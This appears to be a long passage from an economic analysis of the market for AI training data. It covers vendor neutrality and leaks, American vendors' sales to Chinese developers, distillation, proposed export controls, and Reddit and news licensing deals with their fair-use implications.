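Even a vendor with neutral owners could lose customer information when employees change jobs. In September 2025 Scale sued Mercor and Eugene Ling, a former Scale executive who had just joined Mercor. *Scale AI sues rival "unicorn" Mercor* (Axios, 2025) reported Scale's allegation that Ling had copied over a hundred confidential files, some of them on Scale's strategy for a large customer, and passed them to Mercor. If this is true, a customer's information could have reached a vendor the customer had never hired.

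A data supplier's neutrality is also a matter of degree. Nvidia, which trains its own models, and the software company Salesforce were among the 13 named investors in Mercor's $750 million funding round in November 2026 (Riley, 2026, *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*). Neither hired Mercor's chief executive. Most developers would probably tolerate such investments, though a large enough stake would worry them.

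Mercor assigns some important customers teams that work for nobody else, so a project manager can't carry one developer's methods to another. Separate teams also reduce the benefit of sharing a vendor, because the second customer gets less of the skill the vendor gained from the first. They offer limited protection against a thief with stolen passwords if the teams keep their work on the same systems.

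Google's contracts probably protected it better than any of these promises, because they let it leave quickly. A developer could also ask for the right to cancel if a competitor buys into the vendor, or for a waiting period before the vendor's staff move to a competitor's project. Penalties for leaks would be harder to enforce. Google would have to prove, for example, that Meta ordered Japanese medical data because of what it had learned at Scale, and Meta could reply that it had noticed its own model was bad at Japanese medicine.

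## American data vendors that serve both American and Chinese developers

Some vendors that supply OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also sell to Chinese developers. In August 2026 Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. On 11 November the newsletter ChinaTalk linked nine vendors to work for Chinese developers. A Chinese developer that buys from these vendors benefits from experts, software and methods that earlier American orders helped pay for, and it may then compete with American developers for users.

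### The $500 million estimate

Forbes got its figure for the market's size from two entrepreneurs in the industry, who passed on estimates from executives at Tencent and ByteDance, according to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk. The executives presumably knew their own budgets but had to guess at their competitors'. The figure covers data labelling of every kind. Forbes gave no separate amount for reinforcement-learning environments, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026), which summarises both investigations.

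Known sales by individual vendors account for only a small part of the total. Roko's Basilisk puts AfterQuery's recurring revenue from Chinese customers at $50 million or more, and Mercor's at about 2% of its second-quarter revenue. Mercor's revenue was running at $2 billion a year in June, and 2% of that would be $40 million. The other $410 million would have to come from Surge AI, Turing and smaller vendors. Surge could account for much of it, since its revenue had passed $1 billion a year by mid-2025, but its Chinese sales aren't public.

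The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Huxiu's, which put all Chinese budgets for advanced data at no more than about $300 million. Both can be right only if a good part of the $500 million pays for ordinary labelling.

Either sum is small by American standards. If six Chinese developers split $500 million evenly, each spends about $83 million. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts each leading American developer's spending at roughly $1 billion a year, twelve times as much. American customers therefore pay for most of what these vendors build and learn.

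### Which vendors sold what

Dagher (2026) writes in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, an article on the legal site Lawfare, that virtually no laws govern the sale of training data to China. Vendors still don't advertise these sales, so the evidence comes from leaked material, anonymous sources and analysts' beliefs.

| Vendor | Evidence of Chinese customers | What it sold them |
|---|---|---|
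| Mercor | Data that ChinaTalk reviewed pointed to Alibaba, and Mercor's chief executive confirms having Chinese customers | Software-engineering environments |
| Surge AI | The research firm SemiAnalysis believes it sold to Moonshot and Z.ai | Environments |
| AfterQuery | Reported revenue of at least $50 million | Unknown |
| Turing | ChinaTalk names it | Unknown |
| Abundant, Pareto, DeccanAI, Eaglepoint, Invisible | ChinaTalk names them | Varied, and not necessarily environments |

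The case against Mercor is the most specific. Forbes had described messages that suggested purchases by an Alibaba employee but didn't identify the goods, which ChinaTalk's investigation later did. For the other eight vendors, EconoTimes cautions that the type of work and the strength of the evidence varied.

Roko's Basilisk reported that Tencent had prepared a request for data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI systems. ChinaTalk warned that training environments for cybersecurity or biology could have military or criminal uses, but it did not show that any reported sale covered either field.

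*Top US data companies supplying data to Chinese AI* (King, 2026) reported at the end of August that Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing had not answered questions from the New York Post. Mercor answered in December, after competitors publicly attacked it.

### The argument over Mercor

*Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*, Куликова's Russian account of a Forbes story, reports that Ali Ansari, who runs the data vendor Micro1, and a founder of Scale AI criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, confirmed that it has such customers and said they bring in less than 1% of revenue. He denied that Mercor was helping anyone copy the models of OpenAI or Anthropic.

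The critics' companies, Micro1 and Scale, compete with Mercor and could gain American customers, who might prefer a vendor that doesn't sell to China. Scale also sued Mercor in 2025 over allegedly stolen files. Mercor also benefits from Foody's answer that the Chinese share is "less than 1%". That is lower than the 2% reported for the second quarter, but the two figures may cover different periods, and the share would have shrunk if American orders grew faster than Chinese ones.

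Mercor plans to open an office in Asia next year, partly to win more Chinese developers, according to two people cited in The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

The Chinese share of Mercor's revenue is a poor measure of what its American customers could lose, because shared data is cheap and can still improve a competitor's model. One per cent of $2 billion is $20 million, which would buy 40,000 tasks at $500 each, a plausible price for shared data. That is close to the 50,000 tasks that Foody says a leading developer might order in a month.

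### How earlier orders lower a later buyer's costs

Suppose an American developer orders 500 office tasks. The vendor spends $200,000 on a simulated workplace, $100,000 on finding and testing experts, and $500,000 on having them write the tasks. Some months later, a Chinese developer also wants 500 office tasks. The vendor's cost for the second set depends on how much it can reuse from the first.

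| What the vendor uses again | Cost of the later order |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $800,000 |
| The experts it has already found | $700,000 |
| The experts and the simulated workplace | $500,000 |
| Both, and better methods that save a fifth of the experts' time | $400,000 |
| The finished tasks themselves | Almost nothing |

The amounts are invented, but reporting supports several of the rows. ChinaTalk said that vendors may adapt or reuse environments, and Forbes described standardised datasets that vendors can offer to several buyers. Dagher says the methods improve as a developer trains on an order, finds what its model still can't do, and comes back for better scoring, new workplaces and different experts. He argues that years of this have concentrated the know-how in a few companies, and cites an industry count in which four American vendors have more than 75% of the market.

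The fixed costs can be large. Dagher writes that Mercor assembled 256 professionals, with nearly 13 years' experience on average, and had them spend five to ten days building simulated companies for one set of tests. At eight hours a day and $150 an hour, their work would cost between $1.5 million and $3.1 million. The vendor keeps the list of people who did such work well, regardless of who pays for it.

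The vendor decides whether to pass any of the saving on to the later buyer, and it will charge as much as it can, up to the cost of the buyer's next-best option. A Chinese developer that could do the work itself for $800,000 might pay $750,000 for tasks that cost the vendor $400,000, and most of the benefit of the American order would go to the vendor. If four companies really hold three quarters of the market, they probably keep much of the saving. Competition among the dozens of small environment startups should push prices down for simpler products.

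A later buyer saves time whatever price it pays. Forbes reported that ready-made data may reduce the time that Chinese developers spend testing approaches to training. They can also see from a vendor's catalogue which kinds of task earlier buyers found worth buying. American developers learned this by experiment and paid for the experiments that failed.

The American developer may benefit too, if the prospect of selling to a Chinese developer leads the vendor to improve the dataset or lower its price.

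### Reselling a customer's data and reusing a skill

The headline of the Russian article accuses Mercor of "selling OpenAI's data to China". That would mean Mercor passed on material that belonged to OpenAI: tasks it commissioned, its rubrics, or records of its models' mistakes. This would probably break the contract and could be theft. But reusing a skill is ordinary business, as when a tax accountant uses what she learned from one client's return to prepare another's.

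The published evidence is about skills and about goods that vendors are allowed to sell more than once. As EconoTimes summarises them, Forbes and ChinaTalk both described practices compatible with honest contracts, and neither showed a vendor delivering an American developer's custom data to a Chinese one.

Some work falls between the two and is hard to classify. Suppose a vendor writes 1,000 insurance tasks for Anthropic under an exclusive licence, then has the same experts write 1,000 more for Alibaba in the same simulated claims office. No task appears twice, but the second set teaches a model much of what the first did. The licence covers the tasks but probably not the experts, so the four-to-five-fold premium that some developers pay for exclusivity would buy a smaller lead than it seems to. Anthropic could ask for a contract that also covers the simulated office, or one that bars the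 experts from similar work for a year. The vendor would charge more for either, since it would lose a second order that is cheap to fill.

A developer that only wants its secrets kept needs less than this. It needs the vendor not to reveal its order, and the problem of leakage is what drove customers away from Scale. A vendor can keep an order secret and still sell Alibaba everything it learned about writing good insurance tasks.

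### Did the data improve Chinese models?

In a January analysis of the environment market published by SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel wrote that they thought Surge AI had sold environments to two Chinese developers, Moonshot and Z.ai. They believed these environments had "played a huge part in increasing the capabilities" of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Both models also had other sources of improvement, including compute and their developers' own research. Only Moonshot and Z.ai could settle the question, by training the same model with and without the purchased environments.

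However, according to the same analysis, most Chinese developers had only begun to scale up reinforcement learning, and Alibaba's Qwen team used about 5% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training. Moonshot and Z.ai may have been further along. If they weren't, the environments would have had to produce large gains with little compute.

In a guide published on 1 September 2026, Mercor described an experiment on one of Alibaba's models, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. Mercor post-trained the model on 1,928 tasks prepared by its specialists, then tested it on a separate benchmark of 480 tasks. The share the model solved on the first attempt rose from 16.11% to 27.29%, or from about 77 tasks to about 131.

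Chance can't explain a rise of 11 points, because with 480 tasks, it would rarely move the difference between two scores by more than about 5 points. Distillation can't explain it either, because Mercor compared the same model before and after training on the tasks. At the usual $200 to $2,000 a task, the whole set would sell for between $390,000 and $3.9 million. The upper figure is under 5% of the $83 million that a large Chinese developer spends on average with American vendors.

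However, Mercor sells such tasks and chose which result to publish. If the benchmark closely resembles the training tasks, the score is weak evidence of how well the model does other kinds of work. The test also didn't compare the tasks with other uses of the same money, such as more compute or cheaper tasks written by an AI model. The experiment shows what a Chinese developer could gain from Mercor's data, but not that any has, because anyone can download and train this model. Mercor's guide doesn't mention any purchase by Alibaba.

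An American developer loses from such a gain only if users switch, and some might. Moonshot said that its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, could match models from Anthropic and OpenAI on certain tasks. By late August, Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about offering K3 on their cloud services and wanted up to 30% of the revenue, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). Many American companies rent their AI models through those services.

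K3's weights are public, so other developers can benefit from whatever data went into it. Anyone may download and modify the model, including small American developers that could never have afforded Surge's prices. Most would rent access to it, since K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is expensive to run.

### Copying a rival's model instead of buying data

American officials have a different explanation for the progress of Chinese models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation.

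OpenAI said in January 2025, before K3, that it had seen signs of distillation by DeepSeek. In September 2026 three US agencies said that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, may have taken large numbers of answers from American models, using fake accounts and relay services to send millions of requests. China's foreign ministry denied the accusation. Easy Mandarin News' *U.S. Says Six Chinese AI Companies Learned Extensively from U.S. Models* (2026) reports that the agencies have not released their full records, so outsiders can't check the claim.

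On 10 September, Anthropic released a 154-page report on seven Chinese companies, according to The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic*. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from restrictions on them, but it has the records of who queried its models.

Distillation and purchased data may both have contributed, perhaps to different models. Kourabi and Patel wrote about models from late 2025, and Kratsios about one from July 2026. Alibaba has been linked to both practices. ChinaTalk linked it to Mercor's environments, and *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026) describes its alleged distillation campaign against Anthropic's models as larger than DeepSeek's or Moonshot's.

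Distillation works like a cheap substitute for buying data. In the fierce case of Red and Green, a developer that alone had the data earned $17 million and its rival earned $4 million, while each earned $9 million if both had it. Let s be the share of the data's effect that a rival can copy by querying the buyer's finished model. At s = 0.7, the buyer's earnings fall 70% of the way from $17 million to $9 million, to $11.4 million. The rival's rise 70% of the way from $4 million to $9 million, to $7.5 million.

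The exclusive licence was worth 17 − 4 = 13. It is now worth 11.4 − 7.5 = 3.9. An ordinary licence was worth 9 − 4 = 5, and is now worth 9 − 7.5 = 1.5. Both prices are 30% of what they were. The general rule is

price with distillation = (1 − s) × price without it.

The vendor's choice between one buyer and two stays the same, but it earns less either way. If the data cost 9 to make, the vendor would make it to earn 13 but not to earn 3.9. A rival that copies the model therefore also reduces the supply of new data, which leaves less to copy.

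Unlike in the example, copying takes time and money. A rival can query a model only after its release, so the buyer keeps its lead until then. The rival must pay for fake accounts, relays and millions of requests. Copying may also bring penalties. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in July that he was considering sanctions against Moonshot.

Anthropic alleged that DeepSeek and Moonshot had been sending sensitive data from their own users to its Claude models, and China's internet regulator began an investigation. If the allegation is true, the two companies passed information about their customers to the American competitor they were supposedly copying.

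Stronger defences at one American developer can also shift distillation to another. DeepSeek and Moonshot reportedly began training on outputs from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities Through Distillation* (2026). Anthropic had no reason to consider the harm to OpenAI when deciding how much to spend on security.

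If American developers all closed this route, Chinese demand for purchased data should rise, and s would fall towards zero. The US government and American developers began a broader clampdown in November, including a new Commerce Department rule, according to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. Mercor's plan for an Asian office became known the same month. The timing fits the prediction, but Mercor would have had reasons to expand anyway.

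A Chinese developer that buys data from these vendors may still be learning partly, if indirectly, from American models such as Claude or GPT. Dagher writes that vendors use leading models to generate data and to judge other models' attempts, and Foody has confirmed that Mercor spends more on AI models than on its employees.

Many Chinese developers build their own data instead of buying or copying it. The American researcher Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading ones in spring 2026 and found almost no data industry comparable to the American one. According to notes on his account by bayesiansapien (2026), developers preferred to build environments and data themselves because local data was poor. Dagher instead reads the lack of a comparable industry as a sign that China depends on American vendors.

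### Should the United States stop the sales?

Dagher wants the US government to ban the sale of custom training data to listed Chinese developers. The Justice Department already runs a programme, based on a 2024 executive order, that stops companies from selling Americans' personal data in bulk to China. The programme doesn't cover data unrelated to an individual, so it excludes most training environments. Dagher proposes a new order and a new rule covering "AI development services", from expert reasoning to reinforcement-learning environments. Vendors would also have to find out who owns any unlisted customer and what it will train, and they would be liable if they ignored obvious warning signs.

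The economic argument for such a rule is stronger than he makes it. Suppose a vendor can earn $2 million by selling a dataset to a Chinese developer, and the sale would cost five American developers $1 million each in lost business, or $5 million in total. None of the five would pay the vendor $2 million to refuse, because each would save only $1 million and the rest of the benefit would go to the other four. They could share the payment, but competition authorities would scrutinize an agreement among competitors about whom their supplier may serve, and a ban makes that agreement unnecessary.

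This reasoning includes the losses of five companies but leaves out the gains to the Chinese developer and its users, some of whom are American. If the dataset improves an open model that thousands of American companies rent cheaply, the sale could be good for the United States as a whole even though it hurts OpenAI. Dagher is more concerned with national security, and sees American know-how in making data as a strategic asset like advanced chips.

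He argues that controls on data could be enforced even though data is easy to copy. Vendors have only a handful of well-known customers, so checking them is practical. The law behind the programme rewards whistleblowers with 10% to 30% of penalties, from a $300 million fund, and the vendors employ tens of thousands of contractors who might report a sale. He adds that chip controls have continued despite smuggling. The comparison is only partly convincing, because one leaked copy of a dataset can serve every developer in China, while a smuggled chip serves one buyer.

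A harder objection is that Dagher's rule may not cover off-the-shelf data. He limits it to services designed to a customer's specification, and exempts open environments and datasets available to the general public. He does this partly because an American law, the Berman Amendment, keeps the president from using emergency powers to block "informational materials", such as books and films. Off-the-shelf data isn't made to any customer's specification, and Mercor might argue that its catalogue is an expensive publication. If a court agreed, the rule would stop custom orders but allow resale, the kind of sale in which a Chinese buyer benefits most directly from work already done for others.

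The effect on China also depends on what its developers could use instead. Dagher cites a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that Chinese developers turn to American models' outputs because their own data industry is immature, and that this "spares Chinese developers' own limited compute for other uses". If that is right, a ban on data sales without effective limits on distillation would mostly send them back to distilling American models. With both measures, they would have to spend more of their own compute and labour, probably substantially more for a few years. That would also create customers for Chinese vendors. Kourabi and Patel reported in January that Chinese venture capital firms were already trying to build vendors that would charge less than American ones.

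A ban on sales to Chinese developers would raise prices only slightly for American developers. If vendors lost $500 million of sales at a gross margin of 33%, they would lose $165 million in profit. Recovering that from the remaining market, about $8.8 billion based on Slator's estimate, would raise prices by about 2%. If all the lost sales were copies that cost nothing to make, the increase would be nearly 6%. The ban would hurt AfterQuery and other vendors with many Chinese customers much more.

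Some have proposed milder measures. Hovde argued in 2025 that the Commerce Department's export-control bureau should monitor data vendors, as well as foreign investors who might use a stake in one to reach valuable American data. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, wants vendors to choose between Chinese customers and the US government. According to King, McCaul objects to companies serving the Pentagon while improving the AI of a firm on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. His condition would not require a new licensing system, but it would bind only vendors that want federal contracts.

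China may also restrict the trade. Its commerce ministry has reportedly consulted Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, about limiting the transfer of important training data out of the country, but it has not yet issued rules. Broad limits could stop some purchases from American vendors as well as exports. To order custom tasks, a Chinese developer normally has to explain what its model gets wrong and may need to send examples, and Beijing could treat those as important data too. Off-the-shelf purchases would be the easiest to continue because the buyer sends no data.

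## Licences for forums, news and books whose contents overlap

Developers also license text that already exists, such as a forum's posts or a newspaper's archive. The owner can sell the same text to every developer, and the best-known owners seem mostly to have done so, although some commentators call their deals exclusive. Archives also overlap, which lowers the price each owner can get and means that one developer's licence can change what another has to pay.

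### What Google and OpenAI pay Reddit

In February 2024 Google agreed to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year for live access to its forums. Neither company disclosed the terms, according to Engadget's *Reddit is licensing its content to Google*. Reddit signed a similar deal with OpenAI a few months later, which CJR (2025) puts at around $70 million a year. Both sums are press estimates. The second deal lets OpenAI train on the posts and display them in ChatGPT, according to Fortune (2024).

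Reddit's accounts are consistent with the estimates. Reddit (2026) reports $140 million in "other revenue", the line that includes licensing, for 2025, and the two deals would account for $130 million of it. The most recent quarter's figures come from *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026).

| Period | Other revenue ($ million) | Total revenue ($ million) | Share |
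|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15 | 804 | 1.9% |
| 2024 | 115 | 1,300 | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 140 | 2,203 | 6.4% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 48 | 895 | 5.4% |

As Reddit prepared to go public in early 2024, it told investors that its data contracts would pay at least $203 million over the next two to three years, according to 404 Media. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026), a study of 73 public data deals, treats this as money Reddit had already received. Reddit can't have received it by then, since its other revenue for all of 2023 was $15 million.

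At the end of 2025, Reddit expected existing contracts, mostly content licences, to bring in $118.9 million in 2026 and $24.8 million in 2027. The 2027 amount is about ten weeks' income at $130 million a year, so most of those licences probably expire by early 2027.

Reddit has not announced replacement licences. Bloomberg's *Reddit in Talks to Strike Next AI Content Pact With Google* (2025) described early talks in which Reddit wanted Google to encourage its users to contribute to the forums. In July 2026, International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026) covered reports that Reddit would not extend the first deal, and Reddit's shares fell that day. The Straits Times' *Reddit stock rout on lack of AI deals* (2026) reported that they fell another 21%, a record, after the company published results without any new licences. Rijo's site attributed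 a fall after the same results to worries about search traffic, so the lack of licences may explain only part of the drop.

Google pays to license Reddit's posts and also sends Reddit many of its visitors. In October 2026 Reddit warned that this traffic was shrinking and that its daily users could fall by a tenth or more by the end of the year. If people read Reddit's posts in Google's AI answers and don't click through, the licence costs Reddit advertising revenue. Google's fee of about $15 million a quarter would offset a fall of less than 2% in that revenue.

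### Are the deals exclusive?

García, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, says that OpenAI has exclusive licences from Reddit, the Associated Press (AP) and News Corp, and that Amazon has one from the New York Times. She cites no contract clause for any of them.

The description does not fit Reddit, because Google and OpenAI compete directly and have both held licences since May 2024. Reddit's chief operating officer, Jen Wong, said in early 2025 that the company works only with partners that accept its conditions on users' privacy and on how they represent Reddit, according to Slashdot's *AI Licensing Deals With Google and OpenAI*, which quotes the trade magazine Adweek. A third developer could presumably accept the same conditions. Under the rule for exclusive sale, Reddit would have chosen a single buyer only if that buyer had offered more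 than the $130 million a year that the two pay together.

Google got something close to exclusivity in search. Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines stopped returning full Reddit results in 2024. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* attributed this to Google's AI deal with Reddit. An owner can therefore license its text for training to several developers while only one search engine shows full results from it.

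| Owner | Buyer | Reported terms | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Google and OpenAI | About $60 million and $70 million a year | No |
| AP | OpenAI | Flat fee for two years, amount undisclosed | Probably not |
| News Corp | OpenAI | More than $250 million over five years, partly in credits | Unproven |
| HarperCollins | Undisclosed | $5,000 a book, half to the author | Unproven |

Google announced in January 2025 that AP would also supply a live news feed to Gemini. A fully exclusive contract between AP and OpenAI would have prevented that deal, though the deal doesn't show that Google may train on AP's archive.

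García argues that the size of News Corp's deal locks out developers with less money. Her argument is about price, and News Corp could sell the same access to anyone else able to pay. The New York Times was already suing OpenAI over its training data when the newspaper signed with Amazon, so OpenAI lacked a licence because of that dispute, whatever Amazon's contract contains.

Peukert, another ProMarket contributor, claims more cautiously that such deals "can be exclusive or de facto exclusive". He says early access or volume discounts can put other developers at a disadvantage even without an exclusivity clause. That is plausible, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas found that most of the large licences on their list were non-exclusive.

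### Developers that don't pay

A licence gives Google less of an advantage if its competitors can copy the same Reddit posts for free. Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that the company had kept collecting posts after saying it had stopped. Reddit later sued Perplexity, an AI search company, and three other firms over alleged scraping, according to Particle News, a news-summary site.

These lawsuits also benefit Google and OpenAI if Reddit wins, because their competitors will then have to pay for the posts or do without them. If Reddit loses, the two companies will together have paid about $130 million a year for text that others get free, though the live feed and legal certainty may also be worth something to them. Reddit's users keep the copyright in what they write, so Reddit relied on its terms of use against Anthropic, and court rulings on copyright don't directly settle that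 dispute.

### Why similar archives sell cheaply

Suppose two newspapers' archives, X and Y, cover the same events. Either alone is worth $10 million to a developer, but the two together are worth only $13 million because the second mostly repeats the first.

If different companies own the archives, each can charge about $3 million. Suppose both start by asking $6 million. The developer buys only one, since the second would add just $3 million in value, so the other owner cuts its price to $5.9 million to win the sale. They keep undercutting each other until both ask $3 million. At that price the developer buys both, so neither owner gains by going lower. The owners collect $6 million in total, and the developer keeps the remaining $7 million of the archives' value.

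A company that owned both archives would charge 13 for the pair and leave the developer no gain. That is 7 more than two separate owners would earn together, and the difference equals the overlap in the archives' value (10 + 10 − 13). If a third similar archive raised the total value only to 14, three separate owners could charge 1 each, and the owners' combined income would fall from 6 to 3.

When archives overlap, one developer's exclusive licence can also raise another's costs. With both archives on sale, Green can expect to pay 6 for the pair and keep 7. If Red buys X exclusively, the owner of Y no longer has a competitor and can charge Green 10. Green then has one archive and keeps nothing, so it is 7 worse off, before counting any users it loses to Red, and the owner of Y earns 7 more.

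### When the buyer already holds similar data

A developer that already has X, perhaps because it copied the archive before the owner put up a paywall, will pay at most 3 for Y. If one owner sells both, that developer will still pay only 3 for the pair, while a newcomer pays 13. This favours established developers, which collected much of the web while it was free.

An owner can charge this way only if it knows what data each buyer holds, which developers rarely reveal. In *Selling Training Data*, Huang and colleagues study this problem for a single seller that can supply a dataset of any quality at no extra cost. The buyer knows how well a model trained on its own data performs, but the seller knows only how common each kind of buyer is, and it posts a menu of datasets and prices.

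In their example of AI providers with safety classifiers, the seller would like to charge 0.10 for a small correction, 0.26 for a larger one and 0.35 for a dataset that removes every error. The last price equals the value of 35 more correct answers in every 100. Because providers can adjust their own classifiers, the seller offers only the complete dataset, at 0.30. All three kinds of provider buy it, and those that would have paid 0.35 save 0.05.

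A provider with more informative data can always use it as if it were less informative, so after paying it must end up at least as well off as a provider with less informative data. Huang and colleagues extend the result to classifiers that sort items into more than two categories, if the buyers' datasets share a clean core and differ only in their labelling errors.

If the result carries over to archives, the owner of Y would set one price for everyone. Suppose six of ten interested developers already hold X. At a price of 3, all ten buy Y and the owner earns 30. At a price of 10, only the four without X buy it, but the owner earns 40. The owner therefore charges 10, and the six that hold X go without Y. A developer with similar data pays less only if the owner can tell what it has, which is more likely when they negotiate a deal than when the owner uses a price list.

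The model assumes that mistakes in the purchased data are unrelated to mistakes in the buyer's own data. Two newspapers that reprint the same news agency report share its errors, so a second newspaper archive probably adds less than the model predicts.

Firms that collect data to resell it also earn less when their data overlaps. In Ichihashi's *Competing Data Intermediaries* (2021), consumers can give the same data to several resellers, which then compete to sell it and drive down its price. Resellers therefore have little reason to outbid one another for data a competitor already has, and competition between them does little to benefit consumers.

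### Selling together

The undercutting gets worse with thousands of sellers. *Market Design for AI* (Farboodi, Golrezaei and Shahshahani, 2026) models many creators who sell to one developer. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality, and the developer sets the price it pays for that quality. The price is lower when the creators' work is more alike, because each sale gives the developer part of what the other creators could offer.

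As a result, the developer's model has exactly half the quality that would be best for the creators and the developer combined. This fraction is the same however similar the creators' work is, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from the developer being the only buyer. Competition among developers might reduce the shortfall.

The shortfall is also uneven. Original creators cut their effort by nearly half, while creators of conventional work put in about as much effort as they should, since more conventional work would add little to what others supply. Farboodi and colleagues say their analysis is preliminary, and they have not finished the part about how this would degrade AI models over time.

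They propose a collective licensing body that sells many creators' rights together, as ASCAP and BMI do for American songwriters. The body would act as the joint owner in the example, so the developer couldn't play one creator off against another. It would charge a large fixed fee for access and a small fee for volume, and pay a bonus for original work. Peukert lists existing collective licences for AI from the Copyright Clearance Center in the United States, the Copyright Agency in Australia and VG WORT in Germany.

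A joint seller could charge 9 for X and Y, which would give each owner 4.5 instead of 3 and still leave the developer 4. But competitors that agree on a price usually break competition law, which is why ASCAP and BMI have operated under American court decrees since 1941. A large fixed fee would also be hardest on small developers, an effect that Farboodi and colleagues' model leaves out because it has only one developer.

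### What one licence does to other developers' costs

The first public price gives later buyers and sellers a figure to start from. Three months after Google's $60 million price became known, Reddit made its deal with OpenAI for an estimated $70 million. Most deals have no known price to start from, though. Jia and colleagues found an amount for only 16 of the 73 deals. Most of the news licences they describe have a flat fee regardless of use.

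A licence can also weaken other developers' position in court. American copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and one of the four factors judges weigh is harm to the market for the original work. If developers regularly pay for training text, copyright owners can argue that a developer that copied their text without paying deprived them of a fee.

Courts have accepted such arguments. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), an appeals court ruled against an oil company whose scientists photocopied journal articles, partly because the company could have bought photocopying licences. In February 2025, the judge in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, a case about a legal search tool, counted harm to a potential market for AI training data against Ross. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a report that May because developers could buy licences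 for some kinds of work.

In June 2025, in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two California judges rejected the argument that training without a licence harms copyright owners by depriving them of licence fees. They regarded it as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law already entitles it to one. Whether a developer's licence counts against its competitors may therefore depend on the judge.

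Suppose, for example, that a newspaper sues Green for $200 million and has a 30% chance of winning. Green should be willing to pay up to $60 million for a licence that ends the case. If Red's licence with another newspaper raises the first newspaper's chance of winning to 35%, Green should be willing to pay up to $70 million. Red had no reason to consider this extra $10 million when it signed its licence.

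One developer's court victory can also lower other developers' costs. The *Bartz* judge ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but had no right to the copies it had downloaded from pirate sites. Anthropic agreed that September to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to settle the piracy claims. Under the ruling, a developer could buy an ordinary copy of a book for perhaps $20 and train on it without paying HarperCollins's $5,000 licence fee. The licence would still provide legal certainty and a clean digital file, but at a high price.

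The law remained unsettled when Farboodi and colleagues reviewed it in January 2026. The judge in *Kadrey*, a case with facts similar to those in *Bartz*, found that Meta's training on pirated books was fair use but stressed that the plaintiffs might have won with better evidence. Neither decision binds other judges. García adds that a developer can win one case and still have to fight the next, and that the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* made judges look harder at whether a commercial use replaces the original. A licence is partly insurance against these lawsuits, so its price should fall if courts settle on fair use and rise if they don't.

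### Do licences keep small developers out?

Peukert argues that licensing adds fixed costs, such as negotiating and auditing each contract, that only a few developers can afford. Licensing Reddit at Google's price and News Corp at OpenAI's would cost a developer about $110 million a year. That is less than 1% of the $19 billion that OpenAI may spend on research and development compute in 2026, but a quarter of the $435 million that Cohere, a smaller developer, had raised by March 2024. García believes such deals build a "data moat" around the largest firms.

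Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, treat data as a cost of doing business, like computers or staff. They consider it a barrier only if it delays new competitors and an intervention would leave consumers better off. They point out that investors had put $553 million into Mistral and $5 billion into Anthropic by March 2024, and that 17 developers had models better than the original GPT-4 by that November. Because data is non-rival, its owners have reason to sell to small developers as well as large ones.

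Much of this evidence comes from a period when developers could use the open web without paying. Abbott and Marar note that OpenAI trained GPT-3 entirely on public web data. Their examples show that the need for data didn't keep newcomers out while scraping was easy, but not what will happen if courts and paywalls force newcomers to pay. The argument about owners' incentives is stronger, because an owner loses nothing by selling a small developer a cheap licence unless large customers then demand the same price.

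The critics disagree about which text matters. García thinks archives from before about 2022 are becoming more valuable because AI-generated text has since filled the web. Peukert stresses that data goes out of date, citing a field experiment in which personalised news recommendations lost all their advantage after a day and a half without fresh data. If he is right, an exclusive archive protects a developer only briefly, and an exclusive live feed would be a greater threat to competition.

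The 73 deals give each side some support. OpenAI bought 24 of them, Google 6 and Perplexity 3, while the buyers of 8 are unknown. OpenAI made 37% of the deals with a known buyer, a large share for one firm. But no other buyer besides these three appears to have made more than three deals, so the other 32 deals with known buyers must involve at least 11 more firms. Perplexity was a young company when it bought its licences. Google could afford far more than six, and may have bought few because it already holds so much similar text.

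The sums are less informative. The 16 deals with a published amount total $677 million, and News Corp's $250 million would be 37% of that. Small licences are less likely to make the news, so a list of public deals makes the market look more concentrated than it is. The study also doesn't count exclusive deals or record developers that wanted a licence and couldn't get one, which would be the best evidence for the critics. On this evidence, Peukert's point about fixed costs is reasonable, but García's claim that exclusive contracts shut competitors out is not established.

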